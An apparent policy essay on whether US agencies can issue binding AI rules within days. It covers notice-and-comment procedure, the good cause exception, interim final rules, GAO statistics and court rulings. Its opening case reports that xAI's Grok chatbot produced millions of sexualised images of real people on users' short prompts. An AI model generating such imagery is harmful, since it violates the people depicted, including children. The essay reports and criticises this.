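# Can AI Regulators Act Within Days and Keep Their Legal Legitimacy?

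## How binding rules are made and how long they take

Federal agencies in the United States ordinarily make binding rules through notice and comment, which Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. For rules with large economic effects, this commonly takes years. Agencies can also act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which becomes binding before they take comments. The limits on interim final rules matter more now that an AI system can do a great deal of harm before an agency finishes drafting a proposal.

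The Grok episode shows how much faster an AI product can cause harm than regulators can usually make a rule. On 29 December 2025 the social network X launched a feature that let users alter photographs of real people by typing instructions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The instructions could be as short as "remove her clothes", as AFP reported in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that Grok made just over three million such images of men, women or children, over a period that Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives as eleven days. X restricted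 image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January, 16 days after the launch, it announced that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothing. The median American rulemaking takes 401 days from first notice to final rule, according to the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, which describes the process as reasonably quick.

### From proposal to binding rule

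Much of what agencies publish isn't legally binding. Binding rules, called legislative rules, have the same force as a statute, and an agency can issue them only if Congress has authorised it to (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025). The Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking procedure also applies when an agency amends or repeals a rule, so a regulator that gets a rule wrong can't simply correct it the following week.

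The agency first drafts the rule. If the rule is significant enough, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks it against the law, the President's priorities and other agencies' plans. For the most expensive rules, the agency must also send an analysis of costs, benefits and feasible alternatives. A 1993 executive order, not the APA, requires this review. The order allows 90 days, with extensions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. In practice a review takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Most rules do not go through this review. The White House reviewed 449 in 2025, while agencies publish over 2,000 final rules in an average year. But a rule that imposed real costs on AI developers would probably be reviewed.

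The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must name the legal authority for the rule and give either the proposed terms or a description of the issues. Most agencies also print the rule's full proposed text with a long explanation, as Squillace (2024) describes in *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking*, a study for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

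Anyone can then comment on the proposed rule by submitting "written data, views, or arguments", and the agency must consider them. Since at least 1977, courts have also expected agencies to answer the significant points that commenters raise, reasoning that a chance to comment means little if nobody has to reply. An agency that receives a serious technical objection must therefore write a thorough technical answer before it can finish the rule.

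The final rule goes back to OIRA if the proposal did, and the agency publishes it with a statement of its basis and purpose. Under the APA, the rule usually can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. For a major rule (typically one with economic effects of $100 million or more a year), the Congressional Review Act extends the wait to 60 days after publication or after Congress receives the rule, whichever is later. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes both delays.

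Two White House reviews of typical length plus the 60-day wait take about seven months, not counting the drafting, the comment period and the replies to comments.

### How long it takes in practice

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary a lot, mostly because they count from different starting points. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda of planned rules, and found that economically significant rules take about two and a half years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed almost four, according to Legal Planet's summary of the study, *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Some agencies also ask for views before they have a proposal. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that economically significant rules with this extra round took an average of 4.4 years, or 4.7 if the agency also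 had to study the effects on small businesses. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. The sample is small, and GAO itself described its information as limited.

The Cato Institute thinks these numbers are misleading. In its data, 46 percent of rulemakings went from proposal to final rule in under a year, and the very slow ones are concentrated at particular agencies. The EPA's air office typically takes two and a half years on a significant rule, while the agency that runs Medicare takes just over one year.

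Cato and Public Citizen can both be right, because Cato counts from the first public notice, when the agency has often done much of the work, and Public Citizen's headline figure covers only the most expensive rules. For an AI incident, it seems fairer to start counting before the notice, since an agency caught by surprise has no draft ready, though it would presumably also draft faster than an agency working through its regular agenda. The choice hardly matters here, because all the typical figures are far longer than a few days.

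### Ways around the procedure

Congress wrote several exceptions to this process into the APA. Some let agencies create binding duties and others don't, so the first thing to ask about any proposal for fast AI regulation is whether its rules would be binding.

| Route | When an agency can use it | Does it bind the public? | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | Usually on a finding of good cause | Yes | At publication or soon after, with comments later |
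| Final rule with no comment period | On a finding of good cause | Yes | At publication or soon after |
| Direct final rule | Routine or uncontroversial matters | Yes, if nobody objects | After a comment period, usually 30 days |
| Military and foreign affairs rules | When the subject fits | Yes | Possibly at once |
| Rules on agency personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts | When the subject fits | Yes, for those the rule covers | Possibly at once |
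| Interpretive rules, policy statements and internal procedure | At any time | No | At once |
| Exemption in a particular statute | When Congress has written one | Yes | Depends on the statute |

In an emergency, the most important exception to notice and comment is good cause. An agency can skip both steps if it "for good cause finds" that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include that finding in the rule, with a brief statement of reasons. Congress did not define the three grounds. GAO found in 2012 that agencies tend to cite "impracticable" when they face a deadline, "contrary to the public interest" when there is an emergency or a threat to safety, and "unnecessary" for technical corrections or for rules whose content a statute has already fixed. Good cause can also remove the 30-day wait, the 60-day wait for major rules, and the analysis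 of effects on small businesses. When all of these requirements are waived, a rule can bind on the day it is published. Courts decide whether the agency had good cause, and they read the exception narrowly.

Some agencies often rely on this clause. The Coast Guard told Squillace that it uses good cause to set up safety and security zones, and the Department of Transportation uses it for airworthiness directives, which require owners to fix a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft. These rules are narrow, and the agencies have long practice at writing them. Neither would be true of a first rule on what AI models may do.

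An agency with good cause does not have to take public comments before issuing a rule. Many do so anyway, partly because people like to be heard and partly, Squillace suggests, to lower the risk of a lawsuit. This practice led to the interim final rule, which the APA does not mention. The agency publishes a rule that takes effect immediately, invites comments, and typically promises to answer them in a later final version. Despite the name, an interim final rule is fully binding until the agency replaces it, and often the agency never does.

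The direct final rule sounds similar but is nearly useless in a crisis. The agency announces that a rule will take effect on a certain date unless someone objects. A single adverse comment generally forces the agency to withdraw the rule, and any AI restriction worth imposing would draw one within hours. Of the twelve major direct final rules GAO reviewed, eleven came from the Department of Energy, under a statute on energy and water conservation standards.

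An agency can issue an interpretive rule or a policy statement the same day, but neither creates a new duty. In an interpretive rule, the agency explains what it takes existing law to mean. In a policy statement, it announces how it plans to use its discretion. An AI company that ignored either document could be penalized only if it had also broken the underlying statute or an earlier binding rule. The agency can't enforce a policy statement like a rule, because courts accept the exemption from notice and comment only for documents that set no "binding norm". Squillace gives the example of a list of priorities that the Federal Power Commission issued during a natural gas shortage, in which the Commission left itself room to approve plans that departed from the list.

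Finally, Congress can write an exemption for a particular programme. In the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of 2020, it required the Small Business Administration to issue rules for an emergency loan scheme without regard to the APA's notice requirements. The agency therefore didn't have to argue that there was an emergency.

### Power, procedure and reasons

The legitimacy of a fast rule can mean its legal validity, which is whether it would survive review by a court, or its perceived legitimacy, which is whether the public and the regulated companies accept it as rightfully made. These can differ, because a court may uphold a rule that an entire industry thinks was imposed without fair warning, or strike down a ban that most voters wanted.

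The Supreme Court has described notice and comment as giving people fair warning and the agency a chance to avoid errors. Justice Clarence Thomas, borrowing a phrase from the law professor Michael Asimow, called it a "surrogate political process" that makes rulemaking by unelected officials somewhat easier to accept. Judges offered this claim about how people feel without evidence from surveys or experiments, but it suggests that an agency may lose some public acceptance when it acts before hearing comments.

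A rule is legally valid only if Congress gave the agency the power to impose this requirement on these companies, the agency followed the right procedure or qualified for an exception, and the agency gave adequate reasons for what the rule contains. Courts enforce the last requirement under the APA by setting aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A finding of good cause helps the agency meet only the procedural requirement.

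If an American agency had used an interim final rule in January 2026 to forbid every chatbot from editing photographs of real people, a judge might have agreed that the flood of images justified skipping the comment period. X could still have argued that no statute gave the agency authority over chatbots, or that the agency never explained why it also banned edits such as brightening a photo. Haste strengthens the second argument, because an agency that has had only a week to collect evidence, and no public comments on what it overlooked, is more likely to write an overly broad rule and justify it poorly.

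### How fast a legislature moved: the European ban

A legislature can pass a new law to settle whether a regulator has the power to act, as the European Union did after the Grok scandal. The EU's experience shows how fast a legislature can do this when almost everything is favourable.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package mainly to postpone and simplify parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to Niestadt's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the proposal did not include a ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. By 8 January 2026 Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a member of the European Parliament, was demanding a ban in response to AI porn made with Grok, as Rolland-Calligaro reported in *Grok's AI porn must stop* (2026). A week later 57 members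 from across the political spectrum asked the Commission to impose one under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission was supposed to review the Act's list of banned uses every year, but had missed its first deadline in August 2025.

In March the Commission confirmed that the existing Act did not prohibit such apps, even ones that generate child abuse imagery, as The Irish Times reported in *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, added a ban to its version of the omnibus on 13 March, and two parliamentary committees followed five days later. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The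 Council adopted it on 29 June, and the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July. Companies had until 2 December to comply.

The ban applies 338 days after the launch of Grok's feature, with 207 days to make the law and another 131 for companies to adjust. This is quick for a legislature, and quicker than Cato's median for an American rule. The timing was also lucky, because the omnibus had already been proposed when the feature launched. It took 247 days from proposal to publication, so a new bill proposed on launch day and moving at the same pace would have been published in early September.

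Some of that time went into details that a rule written in a week could easily have missed. The ban covers systems intended by their makers to generate such images, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate them and lack adequate safeguards. The legislators limited it to realistic depictions and protected medical simulations and clothing try-on apps. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

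The officials who moved sooner in early 2026 used powers they already had. By mid-January, Britain had brought forward part of an existing act to make creating such deepfakes a crime, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, made a similar point to Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026) in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'*. "Legislative processes are much slower than innovation," he said, and he pointed to the Commission's power to add new technologies to the AI Act's list of risky ones without a new law.

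Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on 3 December, the day after the ban began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

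## How often agencies skip advance comment, and what follows

American agencies often skip advance comment, though mostly for rules that few people would have commented on. The best estimate comes from a 2012 GAO study of the 568 major rules and about 30,000 smaller ones that agencies issued from 2003 to 2010. GAO drew a random sample of 1,338 rules, including every major rule from 2007 onwards, and checked whether the agency had published a proposal first. Agencies had published none for about 35 percent of major rules (plus or minus 7 percentage points) and about 44 percent of the others (plus or minus 4).

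Many of the smaller rules issued without advance comment were routine, such as one in which the Department of Homeland Security changed the operating hours of some drawbridges in Florida. Among major rules, the share issued without advance comment was 18 percent in 1997 (11 of 61 rules), 26 percent in 2008 and 40 percent in 2009.

In August 2026 GAO published a second study, based on a full search rather than a sample. Its analysts looked for every major rule from 20 January 2013 to 20 January 2025 that an agency had labelled interim final or direct final and issued without a proposal. They found 116 interim final rules and 12 direct final rules, out of 1,177 major rules. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116, or 71 percent. For nearly all the rest, they relied on another exception in the APA or on a particular statute. For five rules, GAO could not identify a reason.

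The 128 rules are 11 percent of all major rules in the period. This doesn't show that agencies have skipped advance comment much less often since 2010, because GAO's 2012 and 2026 reports counted different things. In 2012 GAO counted every rule issued without a proposal, whatever the agency called it, and found 109 different names for such rules. Only 47 percent of the major ones were interim rules. In 2026 it counted only rules with one of two labels, so it would have missed a major rule that was issued without a proposal and called simply a "final rule" or a "notice".

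For judging a trend, it is better to use a consistent count, such as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's, which draws on White House review records from January 1994 to August 2021. Interim final rules made up 19.4 percent of the final rules reviewed. Their number rose after crises but showed no clear direction over the whole period. Agencies published about 62 a year in 1998–2000 and 80 a year in the three years that included the September 11 attacks and their aftermath. They published 39 a year in 2006–2008 and 71 a year in 2009–2011, as they carried out the law Congress passed to fight the recession.

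The pandemic produced the same pattern on a larger scale. Agencies issued three to ten of the major rules in GAO's second study each year before 2020, 45 in 2020, and 24 in 2021. The number then returned to roughly its earlier level. This is some evidence against the fear that agencies that get used to emergency rulemaking will never give it up.

In both studies, GAO analysts recorded what each agency wrote in the Federal Register but did not assess whether it had good cause. The 71 percent figure therefore measures how often agencies claim the exception, and courts reject some of those claims.

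### What agencies use good cause for

Agencies usually claim good cause for reasons other than an emergency. In a 2012 study, GAO reviewed 92 major rules for which agencies had claimed good cause, and the agencies said they were responding to an emergency in only 19. More often, Congress had set a deadline that the agency said left too little time for comments (36 rules), or had already dictated the rule's content (31 rules).

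About 70 percent of the 123 major rules that GAO examined in detail involved government payments, such as disaster aid or reimbursement for health care. GAO cautions that its findings about these rules do not extend to others. People waiting for a payment rarely object to getting it quickly, but a rule restricting AI models would impose costs on large companies that can afford to sue. The many payment rules that took effect without trouble are therefore weak evidence about how an AI rule would fare.

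The EPA's record is closer to the case of AI because the agency regulates risky products made by companies that often resist. Lin (2016), in *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation*, searched the Federal Register for every final rule from 1994 to 2014 in which the EPA invoked good cause, and found 874 uses, or about 41 a year. In well over half, the EPA changed nothing of substance and only fixed a typing error, updated a cross-reference or moved a date. In another 138, it made changes it had no discretion to refuse, usually because of a statute or a court decision. In only 16 rules over the 21 years did the EPA make significant changes of its own choosing or in response to pressing events.

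Even those 16 mostly let existing activities continue or delayed new requirements. The closest parallel to an emergency ban on an AI product is a pair of interim final rules from January 1999, in which the EPA banned certain chemicals as refrigerants after new data showed serious health risks. The agency already ran a programme for deciding which refrigerants were acceptable, so it only had to add the chemicals to a list. No American agency has a comparable list of acceptable AI models.

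Lin concludes that the EPA underuses the exception, and proposes that agencies treat it like a preliminary injunction, a court's temporary order freezing a situation until it can hear the full case. The agency would weigh the length of ordinary rulemaking, the harm from delay, the rule's cost to those it covers, and the public interest. It would then issue an interim rule and take comments. Lin thinks this is especially valuable for new technologies, because a product that spreads for five years while an agency deliberates gains customers and lobbyists and becomes much harder to regulate.

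Other scholars worry that agencies use the exception too often. Babette Boliek, a law professor whose work Lin discusses, counted its uses across the whole government and found a sharp rise between 1999 and 2001, after which agencies kept invoking it in about a tenth of rulemakings. Boliek called this "troubling". Lin answers that a count can't show abuse unless someone looks at what the rules did, which seems right. But Lin's own sorting relied on the EPA's explanations of its rules, and the EPA may be unusually cautious, so its restraint doesn't show that a new AI regulator would act the same way. GAO found that the EPA published a proposal for all 30 of its major rules from 2003 to 2010, while agencies as a whole skipped that step for about a third of theirs.

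Lin's favourite example shows how the exception can work when an agency has time to prepare. Oil drilling had grown rapidly on the Fort Berthold Indian Reservation in North Dakota, and the wells were releasing large amounts of polluting vapour. In August 2011 the EPA and the well operators signed agreements to control the vapour for one year while the agency issued individual permits, but the EPA received hundreds of applications and couldn't process them. In August 2012, as the agreements were running out, it issued an interim final rule that limited emissions from the wells directly. Seven months later it published a final version, revised after public comments. The companies had already spent a year operating under agreed controls, which presumably made the rule easier to write and to accept, but a regulator dealing with an AI company for the first time would not have that experience to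 draw on.

### What happens to the late comments

Agencies now almost always ask for comments on their interim final rules. In the 2026 study, GAO found that agencies requested comments on 115 of the 116 rules and received them on 109. The number of comments per rule ranged from one to more than 120,000.

Agencies never issued a final version of 64 of the 116 interim rules (55 percent). GAO could not tell whether agencies had considered the comments on those rules, because they normally publish their responses with the final rule. Agencies did finalize the other 52, and in 49 of those cases they documented that they had considered the comments. A company or citizen who comments on an interim rule can therefore expect a response if the agency finalizes it, but the chance of that is slightly less than even.

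An older and larger count gives a similar result. *Interim Final Rules Not So Interim*, a 2020 study by the think tank American Action Forum, followed 1,392 interim final rules that had gone through White House review since late 1993 and found that agencies had not replaced 852 of them, or 61 percent. Both figures somewhat overstate the neglect. Agencies may still have been working on replacements for the newest rules, and some emergency rules need no replacement because the programme they govern has ended.

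The unanswered comments matter because agencies that do respond to comments often revise their rules. In the 2012 study, GAO looked at 77 major rules on which the agency had some discretion and had asked for comments after issuing the rule. Agencies followed up on 51 of them and changed the text of 31, most often in response to comments. In 2009, for example, the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo. Companies were subject to it for almost two years before the department finalised it in August 2011. After hearing from the public, the department dropped two requirements it decided it didn't need, which made the rule cheaper to follow.

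Agencies may be more likely to revisit rules they already suspect are flawed, so it would be wrong to assume that three in five of the 26 rules without a follow-up also needed changes, though some surely did. One of them defined a "pre-existing condition" for the 2010 health care law (Obamacare). The public sent 4,627 comments on it, and the agency had not published a response when GAO finished its work.

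GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that contains OIRA, encourage agencies to answer such comments. OMB refused at first. It now says it agrees that agencies should respond, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open and OMB plans no further updates. Agencies have a legal reason to issue a final rule, because courts are less likely to cancel an interim rule once a final one has replaced it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

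### What speed costs in analysis

Agencies that hurry also tend to publish less about the economic effects of their rules. In an emergency, the executive order behind White House review requires agencies to comply with it only as far as practicable, and many relied on that provision during the pandemic. GAO found that agencies reported economic effects for 18 of the 55 interim final rules they issued in response to COVID-19, or 33 percent. They did so for 38 of 41 interim final rules issued before the emergency and 14 of 15 issued after it, both 93 percent.

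The drop looks smaller when the Small Business Administration's rules are excluded. The agency issued 30 of the 55 rules while running the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small firms forgivable loans to help them keep paying their staff, and it reported economic effects for none of the 30. The other 25 COVID-19 rules included vaccine requirements for health care workers, and agencies reported economic effects for 18 of them, or 72 percent. So most agencies managed some economic analysis even in a pandemic. GAO checked only whether the information was there, not how good it was.

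The missing analysis probably did little harm in the loan programme, because Congress had already decided to spend the money. It would matter more for a restriction on AI, because a company challenging the rule would ask whether the agency had considered the cost to businesses that rely on the model.

### How fast emergency rules arrive

Skipping advance comment speeds up a rule, but rarely as much as one might expect from the phrase "emergency rule." The table below counts the days from a dated trigger to publication in the Federal Register for five rules agencies issued without a proposal. The dates come from the two GAO studies and Lin. The counts are approximate because a rule can take effect a few days before or after it appears in the Register.

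| Rule | Trigger | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to bar entry from countries with outbreaks | Health emergency declared, 31 January 2020 | 24 March 2020 | 53 |
| Looser Medicare and Medicaid rules for the pandemic | Health emergency declared, 31 January 2020 | 6 April 2020 | 66 |
| Suspension of some oil-spill response requirements | Deepwater Horizon disaster, 20 April 2010 | 30 June 2010 | 71 |
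| First Paycheck Protection Program rule | Health emergency declared, 31 January 2020 | 15 April 2020 | 75 |
| Tighter conditions for H-1B visas for skilled workers | Health emergency declared, 31 January 2020 | 8 October 2020 | 251 |

How fast the agencies appear to have acted depends heavily on which emergency declaration starts the count. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, six weeks after his health secretary had declared a public health emergency. Counting from the later date, the border rule took 11 days, the Medicare rule 24 and the first loan rule 33. The agency's own work on the loan rule took less than 33 days, because Congress first had to create the programme by passing the CARES Act. *Interim Final Rules* (2020), by the think tank American Action Forum, cites the loan rule as a good example of what the procedure is for.

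For an AI incident, it is probably fairest to count from when the government recognises the danger, which in the pandemic was 31 January at the latest. Counted that way, even the quickest of these rules took more than seven weeks. That is much faster than the usual 401 days, but an interim final rule produced at that pace after Grok's undressing feature launched would have arrived more than a month after X withdrew the feature.

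These five rules are cases where both dates are easy to establish, not a representative sample. Agencies that write the same kind of narrow safety rule every week are probably much quicker. But the five suggest that public comment is only one of the things that slow an agency down. Even without it, someone has to decide what the rule should require, draft it and get it approved.

It also helps if a rule relaxes requirements or hands out money, as the Medicare, loan and oil-spill rules did. Only the border and visa rules restricted anyone, and the visa rule is hard to describe as urgent. The Department of Homeland Security claimed good cause for it more than eight months into the health emergency, which was enough time to publish a proposal and take two months of comments.

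### Good cause as a way to repeal rules

Since 2025 the White House has promoted good cause for a different purpose, repealing existing rules. In a memorandum signed on 9 April 2025, "Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations", Trump told agencies to prioritize repealing rules that are unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to do so "without notice and comment" under the good cause exception, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Directs Agencies to Quickly Repeal Unlawful Regulations, Without Notice-and-Comment* (2025).

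Under the memorandum's reasoning, comments are "unnecessary" if a rule is unlawful anyway. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, point out that the agency, not a court, then decides whether the rule is unlawful. An agency that has changed its reading of a statute also usually has some choice about how to respond. It could narrow the rule instead of repealing it, for instance, and comments would help it choose. This objection seems strong, at least where no court has ruled on the regulation.

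OMB went further in October 2025 by setting presumptive deadlines of 14 or 28 days, depending on complexity, for White House review of deregulatory actions, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). These deadlines are far shorter than the usual two and a half months, but they would not help an agency that wanted to restrict an AI model, because they apply only to actions that remove or loosen requirements.

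Nobody has published a full count of how often agencies have followed the memorandum. The closest is a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. *Access Denied* (2025) examines 591 final rules that six agencies issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. The agencies bypassed the normal comment process for 182 of them, or 31 percent. They cited good cause in nearly two-thirds of those cases and gave no reason in a quarter.

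The group's 31 percent is lower than GAO's estimates for 2003 to 2010, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The two counts cover different agencies and use somewhat different categories, and the group's count begins before the April memorandum. Still, 31 percent is not obviously unusual, so the figure alone doesn't support the group's claim that the administration is shutting the public out.

Agencies' behavior is better evidence of change. The Union of Concerned Scientists found 12 direct final rules that agencies postponed after objections, though they were supposed to withdraw them. By September 2025 the agencies had repealed or changed none of the 12. In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality used an interim final rule to remove the regulations that told agencies how to study the environmental effects of their projects. The council received more than 108,000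 comments, and before it had answered them, four departments had issued interim rules removing or altering their own versions of those regulations.

The EPA used interim final rules in July 2025 to postpone deadlines for cutting pollution from oil and gas sites and from steel plants. Environmental groups sued over both. The EPA replaced the rules with final versions that December, and the court dismissed the challenges as moot without deciding whether the agency had good cause.

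Few agencies have relied on the memorandum's central theory, that a rule's unlawfulness is enough to justify skipping comment, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz. The fastest repeal they describe began on 9 April 2025, the same day as the memorandum, when Trump ordered the Department of Energy to repeal a regulation on how much water a shower head may release. The department published the repeal six days later and gave the President's order as its only explanation. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all shower heads already met the repealed standard.

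## What courts accept as good cause

When an agency skips notice and comment and someone sues, a court decides whether the agency had good cause. The House committee that reported on the APA wrote that the good cause exception was "not an 'escape clause'" and that agencies would need legitimate grounds for using it. The Congressional Research Service lists decisions from seven federal appeals courts that treat the exception as narrow and say judges should accept it only reluctantly.

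Agencies still win many of these cases. Judges weigh all the circumstances instead of following a checklist, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a claim will succeed. But nearly every case depends partly on how good the agency's evidence is and how quickly it acted once it knew about the problem.

### The three grounds

"Unnecessary" is the narrowest ground. Courts accept it when an agency has no discretion over the rule's content, or when the change is so trivial that the public would have nothing to say about it. An agency can't use this ground if people raise serious objections. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears an unusually large share of cases against agencies, wouldn't let the EPA rely on the exception even to correct a wording mistake in an earlier rule. A restriction on AI developers would not qualify.

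This reading is a problem for the White House's 2025 memorandum, which told agencies to skip comment when they repeal rules they consider unlawful. The D.C. Circuit held in 1982 that the public should have a say in whether a regulation is defective. In 2020 it let the Interior Department withdraw some rules without comment, but only because the court had already found that the department had used the wrong procedure to issue them.

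Neibart, in *How Courts Might Review Uses of the “Good Cause” Exception to Deregulate*, describes a different defence of these repeals by another legal commentator, Eli Nachmany. Nachmany relies on the "contrary to the public interest" ground, arguing that enforcing an unlawful rule harms the public. That may be true, but Congress let agencies skip notice and comment when the *procedure* would be contrary to the public interest. A rule can harm the public even if a comment period on repealing it would not.

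The "impracticable" ground covers emergencies. Seidenfeld (2023), in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, traces this reading to the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the APA. Under that reading, the agency must face unforeseen circumstances that threaten health, physical safety or national security. The manual's example emphasises immediate safety, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). "Contrary to the public interest" traditionally covers rules that wouldn't work if the agency announced them in advance. Agencies often claim both grounds at once, and judges rarely separate them.

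Some of the legislative history supports a broader exception. While drafting the APA, Congress considered limiting "impracticable" to an "unavoidable lack of time or other emergency" and rejected that wording. An agency could reasonably argue that judges who accept only emergencies apply a stricter test than the statute does.

Some courts apply an easier test when an agency uses good cause only to skip the 30-day wait after publication. They weigh the need for speed against the time people need to prepare. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, found that an agency had good cause to skip the wait but not public comment. More often, agencies give one justification for skipping both, and courts consider the two together.

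### How closely judges look

Appeals courts have disagreed for years about how much to trust an agency that claims good cause. Some apply the deferential "arbitrary and capricious" standard, asking only whether the claim was reasonable and reasonably explained. Others review the claim *de novo*, deciding the question afresh. The D.C. Circuit became the first appeals court to expressly adopt *de novo* review in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014). It reasoned that no agency has special authority to interpret the APA, which applies to all of them.

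Schneider (2021) argues in *Judicial Review of Good Cause Determinations Under the Administrative Procedure Act* that this disagreement changes results. The best evidence comes from eight appeals courts' separate decisions on the same rule. Congress had passed a law requiring sex offenders to register with the authorities, and left the Attorney General to decide how it applied to people convicted before the law existed. More than seven months later, the Attorney General issued an interim rule applying the law to all of them, and gave two reasons for skipping comment: protecting the public and removing legal uncertainty. Defendants around the country who were charged with failing to register then challenged the rule.

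| Appeals court | How closely it looked | Did the Attorney General have good cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit | Deferentially | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit | Deferentially | No, but the court called the error harmless |
| Third, Eighth and Ninth Circuits | Declined to choose a standard | No, even under a deferential one |
| Fourth Circuit | Did not say | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | Did not say, but apparently *de novo* | No |
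| D.C. Circuit | *De novo* | No |

Schneider notes that the two courts that reviewed the question afresh reached the same answer for nearly the same reasons, while the Eleventh Circuit accepted the Attorney General's safety claims at face value. But four other courts also rejected the good-cause claim while applying the deferential standard or assuming that it applied. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the choice of standard has much practical effect, and the table mostly supports that view. The choice probably matters more when the agency has a stronger case than this one.

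The Supreme Court may have settled the dispute in 2024, when it ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now interpret statutes for themselves, though they still defer to agencies on facts and policy. In good cause cases, a court would therefore accept the agency's factual findings unless they are unreasonable, then decide for itself whether those facts justify skipping comment. The D.C. Circuit was already doing this, and said in a footnote to *Sorenson* that it would defer on facts.

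Bolinder (2026) warns judges against blurring the two steps, because deferring to an agency on the law would in effect bring back *Chevron*, and refusing to defer on its policy choices would mean making those choices for it. The steps are hard to separate in a good cause case because an agency's claim that there is an emergency is partly about the facts and partly about what the statute means.

*Loper Bright* may not change many results. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a research and advocacy group, studied the lower courts' first 14 months under the decision and describes an emerging consensus that it has affected outcomes less than people expected. That finding is about agency cases in general, not just good cause. Still, an agency in a hurry should probably spend its time on the evidence, where judges owe it some deference, rather than on clever readings of "impracticable".

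### Evidence of a specific danger

Agencies have the strongest case for good cause when harm has already happened and the rule would plausibly prevent more of it. In *Hawai'i Helicopter Operators Association v. FAA* (1995), the Ninth Circuit upheld the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to issue helicopter safety rules without taking comments first. The agency issued the rules to address a problem that had led to seven fatal helicopter accidents in the previous nine months.

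The D.C. Circuit did the same in *Tri-County Telephone Association v. FCC* (2021), which concerned rules the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued to deal with the damage after hurricanes wrecked telecommunications networks. The emergency was ongoing, and the agency could show that it existed without predicting anything.

*Sorenson* is the standard example of a failed good-cause claim. The FCC pays companies out of a fund to provide services that help people with hearing or speech disabilities use the telephone. It decided that the fund was paying out money too fast and changed the payment rules without taking comments. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the trend was a cause for concern, but thought it was "hardly a crisis". The court wanted "something more than an unsupported assertion", and the FCC hadn't made any factual findings of real danger to the fund that the court could defer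 to.

An agency also can't rely on the general purpose of the law it is enforcing, a point the Third Circuit made about the sex-offender rule. If that purpose were enough, any agency with a safety mission could skip comment whenever it liked. The agency has to identify a particular harm that waiting for comments would cause.

Nobody doubted that the COVID-19 pandemic was an emergency, but courts reached different answers on good cause because each agency had to show that the emergency made its particular rule urgent. The Supreme Court accepted the pandemic as good cause for a vaccination rule for health care workers in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), but district courts in Maryland and Florida rejected it as good cause for other measures.

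A danger doesn't need to have fully materialised for courts to find good cause. After the September 11 attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule that automatically suspended the certificates of certain foreign pilots if the Transportation Security Administration identified them as a security threat. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 2004, accepting that the agency had a legitimate concern about further attacks. In the vaccination case, too, the government was preparing for an expected wave of infections. Both forecasts were based on recent events, which made them much easier to believe. An agency worried about a kind of AI accident that hasn't happened yet would have a harder time showing good cause.

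### Emergencies the agency could have avoided

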